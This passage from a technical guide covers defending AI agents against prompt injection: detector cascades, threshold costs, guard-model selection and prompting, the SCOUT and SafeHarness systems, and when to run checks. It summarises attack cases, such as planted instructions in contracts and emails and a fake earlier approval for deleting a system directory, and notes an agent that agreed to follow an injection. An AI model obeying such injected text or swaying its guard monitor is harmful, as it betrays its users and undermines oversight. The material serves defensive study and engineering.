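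Each stage of such a cascade needs a very high detection rate because later stages can't recover its misses, but it can tolerate a moderate false-positive rate, according to Viola and Jones in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. They note that machine-learning methods usually aim for low overall error rather than very high detection rates. In the example of 100,000 tool results, a detector that flags nothing has an overall error of only 0.01 percent but misses every attack.

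A team should therefore choose its first-pass threshold by weighing the attacks it would catch against the cost of the guard calls. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 99 percent of injections and wrongly flag 15 percent of harmless results. Each week, the guard model would then receive about 10,000 more results and raise about 100 more false alarms, which together would cost about $1,000. The cascade would catch an average of 0.36 more injections a week, so the change is worthwhile if a missed injection costs more than about $2,800.

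Similar cascades now monitor language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that used an activation probe to screen inputs for a language-model classifier. An activation probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal state and needs very little compute. The combination kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone.

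### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The figures of 8.55 injections and 50 false alarms assume that the two detectors' errors are independent, both on injections and on harmless results. For injections, this means the guard model catches 90 percent of those the first pass flags, the same rate as for all injections. In practice, both detectors may react to the same wording.

Correlated misses have little effect in this example. The cascade catches 8.5 injections if the first pass and the guard model never miss the same ones, and up to nine if the guard model mostly misses injections that the first pass also misses.

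Correlated false alarms matter far more. If the guard model checked everything, it would wrongly flag 1,000 harmless results. If all of these are among the 5,000 the first pass wrongly flags, the cascade produces 1,000 false alarms instead of 50. The guard model's false-positive rate on dispatched results would then be 20 percent, even though a test on ordinary traffic would show 1 percent. With f at 20 percent in the earlier formula, the lower threshold for a $1,000 loss rises from 0.017 percent to about 0.12 percent. A team should therefore measure r and f on the calls its gateway dispatches.

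A stronger second model can correct a weaker one's false alarms. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested this by planting instructions in contracts for a language model to review. In their cascade, Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-tier model, read every contract, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 checked only those that Haiku flagged. Haiku alone flagged 80 percent of contracts that contained a harmless instruction to AI reviewers. Adding Opus reduced that to zero, and the cascade still caught 90 percent of the attacks, the same as Haiku alone. The cascade cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract. The harmless-instruction test used 60 contracts, so the cascade's true false-alarm rate on such contracts could still be as high as about 5 percent.

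Acting only when Haiku was at least 95 percent confident was simpler but worked less well. It saved just 0.02 cents per contract, caught 84.4 percent of attacks, and still flagged 65 percent of the contracts with the harmless instruction.

A poor first pass can make a cascade ineffective. The same study also tested eleven small open-weight classifiers on 683 commercial contracts and 510 from a public collection. Two classifiers flagged more than 90 percent of the unmodified contracts in both sets. With either as a first pass, the gateway would avoid less than a tenth of the guard calls. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the unmodified contracts, but it did no better than chance at telling a contract with an injection from the same contract without one.

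Some classifiers detected an attack only when given the attack text alone. One scored three of the four most openly worded injections above its threshold, but flagged only 2 percent of the contracts that contained them. The 95 percent catch rate in the weekly example has to come from tests on whole documents, because tests on isolated attack sentences could greatly overstate the gateway's catch rate.

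### Sending the uncertain cases

The calls worth checking with the guard model are those for which allowing and stopping have about the same expected cost. If a missed attack costs $1,000 and a wrongly stopped call costs $5, these are calls with around a 0.5 percent chance of attack. Some gates instead send the guard model inputs that the first-pass detector scores near 50 percent, where it is least certain. At these costs, a call with a 50 percent chance of attack is well above the upper threshold, and the gateway should stop it.

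*From Detection to Decision* tested a gate that sent inputs to GPT-5.5 for review, starting with those the first-pass detector was least certain about. To bring the share of missed attacks below 1 percent, each of three detectors had to send more than 91.8 percent of the inputs. Attacks that Prompt Guard 2 had confidently classified as safe were among the last to be reviewed. The share of inputs sent for review would differ in ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer attacks, but attacks confidently classified as safe would still get past this kind of gate.

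The reviewer also flagged too many harmless inputs. Its threshold was set to avoid misses, and on the data used to set it, the reviewer caught every attack but flagged 98.6 percent of harmless inputs. The illustrative penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. If the reviewer performed that way in use, sending it an input would always carry a higher expected penalty than stopping the input immediately, because the review would add its own penalty and still stop nearly every harmless input. On the final test data, the whole system flagged 41 to 46 percent of harmless inputs, which is still far too many for a working assistant.

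### Setting thresholds without a price for each error

Many organisations can't estimate the cost of a leaked mailbox, but they can set a limit on false alarms or guard calls and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends judging detectors by their decisions at low false-positive rates as well as by how well they rank attacks above harmless prompts. A detector can rank well overall and still block too many legitimate requests at the threshold the team needs.

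The threshold should also stay the same across tests. *Gate AI* (2026) evaluates a cascade with a single threshold for all its benchmarks, chosen under a fixed cap on false positives using predictions for examples the detector hadn't trained on. If a team instead picks the best threshold for each benchmark, its reported results will be better than it can achieve on live traffic, where inputs aren't labeled with the benchmark they resemble.

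Such a limit still implies a dollar cost for a missed attack, which an auditor can calculate. Suppose a gateway sends calls to the guard model only when their estimated chance of attack is above 0.2 percent. With the costs and guard model used earlier, that lower threshold is right if a missed attack costs about $83. If the organisation applies the same threshold to wire transfers, it is valuing a missed fraudulent transfer at about $83, probably without meaning to.

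### SCOUT: choosing detectors for each input

A fixed cascade always relies on the same first-pass detector, so it repeats that detector's mistakes. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a system that predicts which detectors are likely to be right about a given input. It has seven light detectors: a set of rules, three simple classifiers that work on numerical representations of text, a fine-tuned encoder, and two detectors that use a language model's attention patterns. GPT-4o judges cases they can't settle. A judge call takes about 1.5 seconds, while most of the light detectors take less than a tenth of a second.

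Before using SCOUT, the researchers ran every detector on 400 reference inputs and recorded its verdict, whether the verdict was correct, and how long it took. This record is the detector's "fingerprint". When a new input arrives, SCOUT retrieves the ten reference inputs most like it in structure. It compares features such as the kind of attack and whether the text is an email or a web page, and ignores the topic. For a long email with an instruction hidden in the quoted thread, for example, the retrieved records would show how each detector had performed on similar emails.

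A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads the new input along with a description of each detector and its results on the five closest reference inputs. For each detector, it predicts whether the verdict will be correct and how long the check will take. The model learned from 29,551 examples, first by imitating explanations that another model had written knowing the outcome, then through a reward for accurate predictions. On the main test, it was right 74 percent of the time about the light detectors and 93 percent about the judge.

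SCOUT then runs only the light detectors it predicts will be correct, and combines their verdicts in a weighted vote. A detector's weight is 60 percent its accuracy on the ten similar inputs and 40 percent its accuracy on all 400. Suppose three detectors have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the first two vote "attack" and the third votes "harmless", "attack" gets 1.7 of the total weight of 2.3, or 74 percent.

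If the winning side's share reaches a threshold, SCOUT accepts the vote. Otherwise it calls the judge, unless the predictor forecasts that the judge will be wrong, in which case the vote stands. If the predictor forecasts that no light detector will be correct, SCOUT goes straight to the judge. SCOUT's main results use a threshold of 87.5 percent, so the example above would go to the judge. This threshold is strict, since with seven equally weighted detectors, one dissenting vote would reduce the majority to 86 percent and trigger a judge call.

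To choose a threshold that fits a time budget, an operator can run SCOUT on a sample of traffic, add up the predicted times for each possible threshold, and pick the highest threshold whose total is within the budget. This requires no labelled attacks, although checking whether the threshold meets a target for missed attacks does. On the main test, predicted and actual times differed by 2.5 percent on average. On other data, the predictor underestimated the total by up to 29 percent. The researchers say thresholds chosen this way still transfer, because predicted and actual time both rise with the threshold. That helps an operator compare settings, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen one will meet a fixed time limit, so the budget needs a margin.

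#### How SCOUT performed

The main test, SCOUT-450, has 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs, with extra examples of attacks hidden in long or complicated text. The other three tests each have 1,000 inputs from existing benchmarks. BIPIA and IPI contain injections in outside content, while IHEval contains conflicts between instructions of different priority. The table compares SCOUT with using GPT-4o to judge every input.

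| Test | Attacks missed, judge alone | Attacks missed, SCOUT | Harmless inputs passed, judge alone | Harmless inputs passed, SCOUT | Total time, judge alone | Total time, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT-450 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 97.9% | 92.8% | 656 s | 395 s |
| BIPIA | 4.4% | 2.6% | 83.2% | 96.8% | 1,654 s | 309 s |
| IPI | 14.4% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 1,504 s | 915 s |
| IHEval | 0.8% | 13.8% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 1,476 s | 524 s |

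On SCOUT-450, SCOUT missed 16 attacks and called the judge for 57 percent of inputs. When Zhang and colleagues passed those 16 attacks to a small agent with simulated tools, the agent carried out the injected action every time. The main result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose both the 87.5 percent threshold and the 60/40 weighting from results on the same test set. They kept those settings for the other benchmarks, so those results are better evidence of how SCOUT might perform elsewhere.

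SCOUT's extra false alarms would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If the same error rates held for the 100,000 tool results in the earlier example, SCOUT would catch about 9.4 of the ten injections and the judge alone would catch 8.8. But SCOUT would raise about 7,200 false alarms, compared with 2,100 for the judge alone.

Most of these false alarms occur when the light detectors agree on a wrong answer. They settled 73 of the 195 harmless inputs without the judge and wrongly flagged 13. SCOUT wrongly flagged only one of the other 122, which went to the judge. An operator could reduce false alarms by sending the judge every input that the light detectors vote to block, as Heimann and colleagues did with Haiku's positives. This would add judge calls, and the judge would probably clear some real attacks that the light detectors had caught.

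#### Comparisons with simpler cascades

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler ways of using the same detectors. A majority vote of the light detectors, with no judge, took 26 seconds but missed 25.1 percent of attacks. A cascade without the predictor, which let every light detector vote and called the judge when they disagreed, missed 9.0 percent and took 463 seconds. Another cascade, which gave all votes equal weight, missed 7.8 percent and took 516 seconds. Both cascades passed 93.3 percent of harmless inputs, slightly more than SCOUT.

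Even the cascade without the predictor missed fewer attacks than the judge alone, and it took less time. SCOUT's 6.3 percent means seven fewer missed attacks than that cascade and four fewer than the equal-weight cascade. This is a modest gain from a single test of 255 attacks. It may justify the extra work for a team that already runs several detectors with different strengths, but a team with one detector and one guard model can start with a fixed cascade.

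GPT-4o also judged each case after seeing the five most similar reference inputs and their correct answers. With these examples, it missed only 2.7 percent of attacks, but it passed just 86.7 percent of harmless inputs and took longer than the ordinary judge.

#### Results on other benchmarks

SCOUT was faster than the judge alone on all three outside benchmarks, whether the judge was GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, and it missed fewer attacks in five of the six comparisons. It did especially well on BIPIA, where one of the light detectors was more accurate than GPT-4o.

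The exception was IHEval with GPT-4o, where SCOUT missed 69 of 500 attacks and the judge alone missed four. Most of the light detectors performed little better than chance on IHEval's conflicting instructions, yet SCOUT still decided more than half the inputs without the judge. The judge wrongly flagged 37 percent of harmless inputs, compared with 17 percent for SCOUT. Either rate would be too high for an assistant in daily use. With GPT-5.1, SCOUT missed slightly fewer attacks than the judge, but it called the judge more often and saved less time than with GPT-4o.

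Zhang and colleagues also tried a single filter instead of combining detectors, training the same 4-billion-parameter model directly on examples labelled as attacks or harmless. On SCOUT-450, the filter missed only 2.4 percent of attacks and was more accurate than SCOUT, so a team that compared the two on SCOUT-450 alone would have chosen the filter. But it missed 53 percent of attacks on BIPIA, 75 percent on IPI and 66 percent on IHEval.

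SCOUT depends on having at least one detector that works on the traffic it receives. Its four tests were all in English and didn't include attackers who try to manipulate its choice of detectors. Before raising the share of inputs that the light detectors may decide without the judge, an operator should also send a sample of those inputs to the judge and have people review the disagreements. The IHEval result shows how many attacks could otherwise pass because the light detectors agreed that they were harmless.

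## Choosing the guard model and what to show it

The threshold formulas used fixed values for the guard model's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on which model the team picks, how much of the conversation the model reads, what question it has to answer, and what form the answer takes.

### A fine-tuned safety model or a general one

A team can use a model already trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or prompt a general-purpose model to do it. Le and colleagues compared both kinds on 929 prompts. The 770 harmless prompts came from real traffic to Singapore's public-service chatbots, and the researchers deliberately included some that sound like attacks. For example, one user told the chatbot to ignore all earlier prompts except the first, then asked about claiming a taxi fare. For the 159 attacks, GPT-4o automatically wrote prompts and refined them against the chatbots.

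In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the model flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Type | Seconds per prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 4.8% |
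| ProtectAI | Small classifier | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 17.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Fine-tuned safety model | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Fine-tuned safety model | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General model, prompted | 1.52 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | General model, prompted | 2.02 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 4.8% |
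| GPT-5 mini | General model, prompted | 2.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model, prompted | 5.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | General model, prompted | 4.04 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.4% |

The general models had the highest F1 scores, but gpt-oss-safeguard came close. It and GPT-5 mini each flagged 15 harmless prompts, but it caught 117 attacks while GPT-5 mini caught 132. It took a fifth of the time GPT-5 mini did. The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the two classifiers and Qwen3Guard ran on an Apple M2 chip while gpt-oss-safeguard ran on Groq's hosted service. That probably explains why Qwen3Guard looks slower even though it is a far smaller model.

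The study also covers Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which the table omits. The precision and recall it reports for Guardrails imply that the product flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. Reversing those answers would flag 100 attacks and only 3 harmless prompts, so a mistake in configuration or scoring seems more likely than a detector that performs this badly.

F1 is a poor basis for choosing among the better models because it doesn't account for what each error costs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have similar F1 scores, but GPT-5.1 misses more attacks and Gemini flags twelve times as many harmless prompts. Suppose, as before, that a missed attack costs $1,000 and a wrongly stopped call costs $5, and that these error rates carry over to tool calls. Gemini is the better choice, leaving aside price and waiting time, for calls with more than about a 0.17 percent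 chance of being an attack. If a missed attack costs only $10, GPT-5.1 is better until the chance of an attack reaches about 14 percent.

These rates may well not carry over to injections in tool results, though, because the attacks were prompts sent to a chatbot. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors and two general models on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate office assistants and customer-service agents. Liu ran each benchmark's correct tool calls without a language model to get results known to be harmless, then ran them again with injections planted in the data. The table shows the share of injections caught when each detector's threshold allows 1 percent false alarms. It also includes BIPIA, one of the benchmarks used to test SCOUT.

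| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Here the best fine-tuned classifiers beat the general models, the opposite of the Singapore result. But the general models were small ones from 2024, compressed to use less memory, and they answered with a single word. A larger model that reasons before answering might do better, so Liu's results don't settle which kind is better. They are a reason to test a classifier built for tool results before paying for a general model.

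Training data explains much of the variation among the classifiers. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, so its 95 percent on that benchmark is weak evidence of how it would do on other traffic. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52 percent of the injections that used those 53 instructions and 56 percent of those that used the other nine, so training on the instructions didn't help when the text around them was new. Horizon-Labs was trained on none of the benchmarks' attacks, but its training data did include documents and tool responses with planted instructions. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) also found that training data can matter more than model size. On its test set of 524 cases, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 138 attacks and raised 14 false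 alarms, while a much simpler classifier trained by the paper's method missed 10 attacks and raised 31 false alarms.

False alarms were more predictable than catch rates. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of AgentDojo's harmless results, including a message that only confirmed a password change, and would have stopped 60 percent of the tasks. A team can measure the false alarm rate on its own agent's tool results without any attack data. The catch rates are harder to rely on because Liu used only fixed attacks.

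### How much context to send

More context helps the guard model understand a call, but it uses more tokens and gives an attacker more opportunity to influence the verdict. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares five amounts of context for a judge that reviews the tool calls of security-testing agents. The smallest is a fixed policy and the proposed call, and the largest is the full transcript. In one version, the judge's own model first summarises each tool result. This saves tokens, but the summarising model also reads the attacker's text and may leave out a sentence the judge needs.

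The table applies a similar range to the assistant that tried to forward legal correspondence to a stranger.

| What the guard model sees | What it can work out | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and proposed call | The message contains legal correspondence and is going outside the company | Whether the manager asked for this |
| The manager's request as well | She asked only for a summary | Where the address came from |
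| The origin of each argument, with short excerpts | The address came from a stranger's message | Anything outside the excerpts |
| Full transcript | The whole sequence of events, if it fits | Nothing is hidden, but an attacker may have written much of it |

According to *ScopeJudge*, the two smallest views give an attacker almost no way to inject text, because the operator and the user write everything except the call. The call's arguments can still include text that the agent copied from the attacker, such as the body of an email.

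The user's request is usually the most useful addition to a guard model's input, but only if the model can use it. Sheltron, one of the classifiers in Liu's study, has an input field for the user's goal. When Liu filled it in, a use Sheltron's documentation doesn't cover, the false alarm rate on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4.4 to 69.7 percent. Another field records the text's source. Labeling the same results as tool results instead of "other" cut the false alarm rate from 85.6 to 4.4 percent.

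Formatting also affects how well a detector works. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's results and showing PIGuard only the values cut its false alarms from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false alarms, it still caught only 3 percent of the injections. Better formatting can reduce a suitable detector's false alarms, but it can't make up for training on the wrong kind of text.

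### What to ask

The guard prompt from Le and colleagues defines an attack as an attempt to evade safety rules or obtain harmful content. It treats operational commands such as "restore the original" as legitimate even when they are blunt, which prevents many false alarms in a chatbot. But an instruction in a stranger's email to forward some files is also an operational command and asks for no harmful content, so the guard could treat it as legitimate. A team that reuses this prompt for tool results would need to change the definition of an attack.

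Liu's prompt contains the user's request and one tool result. The model has to judge whether the result is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for, and it is instructed not to flag ordinary requests between people. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 61 to 69 percent of attacks that involved code but only 1 percent of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu didn't try other prompts, so the wording may or may not be the cause. The 1 percent rate matters for attacks like the false invoice approval, which works by changing the summary the manager asked for.

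*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) uses a guard prompt for proposed actions that focuses more directly on where they originate. The prompt defines an action as unsafe if the user didn't explicitly request it, if it follows instructions from outside content, if it could cause harm, or if trusted sources don't confirm its preconditions. Taken literally, the explicit-request test is too strict. A manager who asks for a meeting with a client doesn't explicitly ask the assistant to read her calendar, though it has to. A better test is whether the action is a reasonable step towards her request, and whether its recipients and contents come from sources she meant the assistant to use.

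*AgentTrust* has its judge rate five risks: data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep and reversibility. The gateway can already score reversibility without a language model. The judge is more useful for scope creep, where an action goes beyond the task, because judging that depends on what the user wanted.

### The form of the answer

Le and colleagues' judge must fill in a fixed set of fields as it drafts a verdict, criticises the draft and gives a final verdict. The draft includes the request's category and a rating of the possible harm. If the draft verdict is that the prompt is an attack, the judge checks whether it might be an ordinary instruction in forceful language. If the draft verdict is that the prompt is safe, the judge checks whether it is a request for harmful methods without a protective purpose. The final verdict includes a confidence level of high, medium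 or low.

The gateway converts the judge's answer to a score. "Safe" with high, medium or low confidence becomes 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and "attack" with low, medium or high confidence becomes 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, the gateway stops only prompts that the judge called attacks. With a threshold of 0.3, it also stops prompts that the judge called safe with low confidence. These scores aren't probabilities, so they need calibrating like any other detector's output.

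The order of the fields matters because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, and each part can depend only on what comes before it. *AgentTrust* specifies a format that puts the verdict before the reasoning and the five risk ratings. The explanation may help an auditor, but it comes too late to affect the decision. Le and colleagues make the same criticism of OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks for a verdict with an optional explanation. Their own prompt had a higher F1 than the library's with every model they tried, but the two prompts also differ in their instructions, so the structure may not explain the whole difference.

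Many models can also reason in hidden text before they answer. When Le and colleagues turned this on with a small budget (1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, the "low" setting for GPT models), F1 fell for every model. They suggest that the prompt already spelled out the steps, so more reasoning added complications but no information. This is plausible, but they tested only one prompt and small budgets. Reasoning could raise F1 when the guard prompt only asks for a verdict.

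In a simpler format, the model answers "yes" or "no", and the score comes from the probability it assigns to each word. Liu's judges worked this way. The model outputs only one word, and the score is continuous, so a team can set the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate. However, the model's provider has to expose those probabilities, and the model can't write out any reasoning first.

Combining several judges helped little. Le and colleagues used a weighted sum of the scores from two, three or four models, choosing the weights and the threshold on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. Only four of the ten pairs beat the better of their two models. Two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair they contained, and all five groups of four did worse than the best three they contained. The best combination, GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.90,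 compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.1 alone.

The researchers attribute the losses to conflicting signals. The small number of attacks may also be a cause, since weights that suit about 127 attacks can fail on the other 32. A second judge is worthwhile only if it is right in cases where the first is wrong. A gateway that runs judges in parallel also has to wait for the slowest, which in this study was Haiku, at almost six seconds.

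### SafeHarness's follow-up question

A guard model that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" has to guess when the evidence is thin. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third answer, "uncertain". Rules first score each tool call from 0 to 1 based on the tool, its arguments and any file paths. The system allows calls that score below 0.3, blocks those at 0.7 or above, and sends the rest to a judge, which gives one of the three answers.

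If the judge's verdict is uncertain, the system prompts it again to classify only whether the user's intent or an injection caused the call. If the cause is the user's intent, the system allows the call. If it is an injection, the system blocks the call, restores the last saved state and withdraws the most dangerous class of tools. In one published example, an attacker had planted a fake earlier conversation in which the user approved destructive commands. The judge's first verdict on a command to delete a system directory was uncertain, but in the second check it identified the approval as fabricated.

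The follow-up question works only if the judge's input includes the cause. Lin and colleagues cut the task context to 500 characters for the first question and 1,000 (roughly 160 words) for the second, so the input may leave out a stranger's instruction that comes late in a long email. The software that processes the answers can also get them wrong. For the first question, it takes whichever of the three labels appears first in the opening line, so it would record "Not safe" as "safe". A stricter version would accept only an exact label and treat anything else as no verdict.

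Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 simulated tasks, with no attack and with five kinds of attack. The agent was DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off. The table shows the average share of runs in which it behaved unsafely.

| Agent design | No defence | Safety instructions in the prompt | SafeHarness | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
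| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Agent that stores learned skills | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate for every design, though safety instructions alone achieved about 70 percent of the reduction for the agent with a critic. The results are weaker evidence that it detects injections. With no defence, the single agent behaved unsafely in 47.7 percent of runs without an attack and 44.6 percent of runs with injections in tool results, so the injections hardly seem to have affected it. The correct response to most tasks in the full benchmark is to refuse, so much of the improvement probably came from blocking users' dangerous requests.

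The SafeHarness paper compares the system with other complete systems but doesn't remove its parts one at a time, so the results don't show what the "uncertain" answer or the follow-up question contributed. GPT-4o-mini was also both the guard inside SafeHarness and the grader of the final results, so an unsafe action that it failed to recognise could have counted as a success.

### Injected text aimed at the guard model

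Someone who sends text to the assistant can also write it to sway the guard model's verdict. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes how easily judge models can be misled when developers paste untrusted text into their prompts. It cites earlier work in which models grading maths problems passed trivial inputs that contained no answer. The paper proposes presenting untrusted text to the judge as the result of a made-up tool call, which gives the text a standard place separate from the instructions. This is tidier than using quotation marks and warnings, but agents sometimes follow injections in real tool results, so a guard model might follow them in made-up ones.

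It is safest to show the guard model the attacker's text only when the check requires it. A check for injections in tool results has to read those results, but a check on a proposed action often needs only the user's request, the tool call and a record of where each argument came from.

Withholding tool results from the action check also makes it less likely that one piece of text gets past both checks. Suppose the check on tool results misses 20 percent of injections and the check on actions misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent, 6 percent get past both. If the action check also reads the tool results, the same wording can mislead both checks, and as many as 20 percent could get through. Withholding the text removes this obvious reason for the checks to fail together, but their errors may still not be independent.

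The action check has a drawback, because the guard model can't see what the agent read. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, which contains an account number the agent has never seen before. The user meant the agent to take the number from the file, so its outside origin isn't suspicious in itself. But a guard model that can't see the file can't tell whether the number belongs to the bill or to an instruction that someone added, so it will either stop legitimate payments or allow fraudulent ones.

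*Agent-Sentry* shows its judge a short excerpt from each untrusted source that supplied an argument, along with the user's request, the origin of each argument and a few earlier calls. Tags mark the excerpts as data, and the prompt instructs the judge to treat any command or claim of authority inside them as a sign of attack. The judge allows a value that comes from ordinary descriptive text and blocks one that comes from a command.

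This exposes the judge to much less of the attacker's text than a full transcript would, but a forged bill that simply states the wrong account number would still pass. Catching that requires a different check, such as comparing the number with the supplier's record. The tags may also protect less than they appear to. *Agent-Sentry* cites evidence that tags help models fine-tuned to treat tagged text as data, but it uses them with a model that hasn't had that training.

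The agent's own reasoning needs similar care. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an undefended agent found an injection in a file, described it as a mandatory compliance notification and said it would comply. A guard model that read this might recognise the injection, or it might accept the attacker's claim because the agent had repeated it. *ScopeJudge* also warns that an agent's reasoning may be untrustworthy if the agent is misaligned. If the gateway shows the guard model this reasoning, it should label the reasoning as untrusted.

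The gateway can also limit what a manipulated guard model can do. The guard model needs no tools, and the gateway should accept only a fixed set of labels from it. Any written explanation should go to the log rather than the agent, because it may repeat the injected instruction. SafeHarness takes a greater risk. When its patterns flag a tool result, a model rewrites the result to keep the facts and remove the commands, and the agent receives the new version. If the injection manipulates that model, the agent still reads its output.

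## Running the check in parallel or after the fact

Most of the prompted judges that Le and colleagues tested took 1.5 to 6 seconds per prompt. An agent that waits that long after every tool result will feel slow. The gateway can instead let the agent start its next step during the check, as long as the gateway can stop or undo that step if the guard model flags the tool result.

### Four ways to time the check

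Suppose the mail server returns the morning's messages, including the stranger's email, and the gateway sends that email to a guard model, which takes 8 seconds to check it. The assistant's model takes 5 seconds to write its next tool call, and the tool takes 2 seconds to run. Times in the table are in seconds after the messages arrive.

| Arrangement | Model starts writing | Tool starts | Agent gets the result | Verdict arrives |
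|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the verdict | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 |
| Check while the model writes | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Run the tool but hold its result | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Review afterwards | 0 | 5 | 7 | After the task ends |

If the gateway waits for the guard model's verdict, the agent's model never reads a flagged email. Only injections that the guard model misses can do harm, but the wait delays every clean email by the full 8 seconds.

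If the check runs while the model writes, the model reads the email immediately and the gateway holds any resulting tool call until the verdict arrives. A late flag does little harm because no tool has run. If the email is flagged, the gateway has to discard what the model wrote and remove the email from the model's context. It also has to hold any text meant for the manager's screen until the verdict arrives, because she could otherwise read that an invoice is approved and pay it.

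The guard model can start checking content such as an email as soon as it arrives, while the agent's model is writing, but it can't check a proposed call until the agent's model has written it.

The gateway can save more time by running a harmless tool immediately and holding its result until the guard model returns a verdict. Until then, the only possible harm is from the tool call itself. Searching the company's own mailbox does no harm, but an outside web lookup can leak private data in the request, and holding the reply doesn't undo the leak.

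With review afterwards, the agent may have done anything its permissions allow by the time someone sees the flag. This is acceptable for an agent whose permissions rule out serious harm. Later review is also useful alongside the other arrangements, because a reviewer with the whole session can notice an attack spread over many steps.

These cases lead to the rule that no irreversible action may depend on content whose check is still pending. Irreversible actions include sending anything outside the organisation and showing someone an answer they may act on. Dependence must also be interpreted broadly, because everything in a language model's context can affect its output. The gateway should therefore treat anything the model writes after the email enters its context as dependent on the email.

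### WebAgentGuard

In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a guard model that runs in parallel with web agents, which operate websites through a browser. At each step, the agent and the guard both receive the user's instruction, a screenshot of the page and its text. The agent proposes an action, such as a click, while the guard decides whether the page contains an injection. If the guard approves the page, the gateway runs the action. Otherwise, it asks the user whether to continue, and ends the task if the user refuses.

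The guard model doesn't take the proposed action as input, so it can start as soon as the page loads. Without that input, it blocks both harmless and harmful clicks on a flagged page. This is a sensible default on the web, because a click may open the next page or place an order, and software can't always determine which.

The researchers trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on web pages generated by GPT-5, about half of which contained planted instructions. The models first learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then received a reward for each correct verdict in the required format. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught.

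| Test | WebAgentGuard (8B) | WebAgentGuard (4B) | GPT-4.1 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pages like those used in training | 98.4% | 96.8% | 49.8% | 2.6% |
| Pop-up attacks on popular websites | 90.2% | 70.6% | 80.1% | 2.1% |
| VPI-Bench (attacks visible on the page) | 87.6% | 86.0% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| EIA (attacks that seek private data) | 93.7% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 92.8% |

The first row is the weakest evidence because the test pages came from the same generator as the training pages. VPI-Bench and EIA contained no harmless pages, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent on both. The pop-up test did include harmless pages, and its published accuracy and recall imply that the 8B guard flagged about 8 percent of them. GPT-4.1 flagged none. If false alarms were independent, an agent using the 8B guard would have a 57 percent chance of at least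 one interruption over ten harmless pages.

Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary shopping and map tasks from the WebArena benchmark. They describe the drop in completed tasks as slight, but larger for shopping tasks, which involve longer chains of dependent actions. They recovered part of the loss by letting a simulated user confirm a flagged page once. Every flag in this test was a false alarm, so the user was always right to continue.

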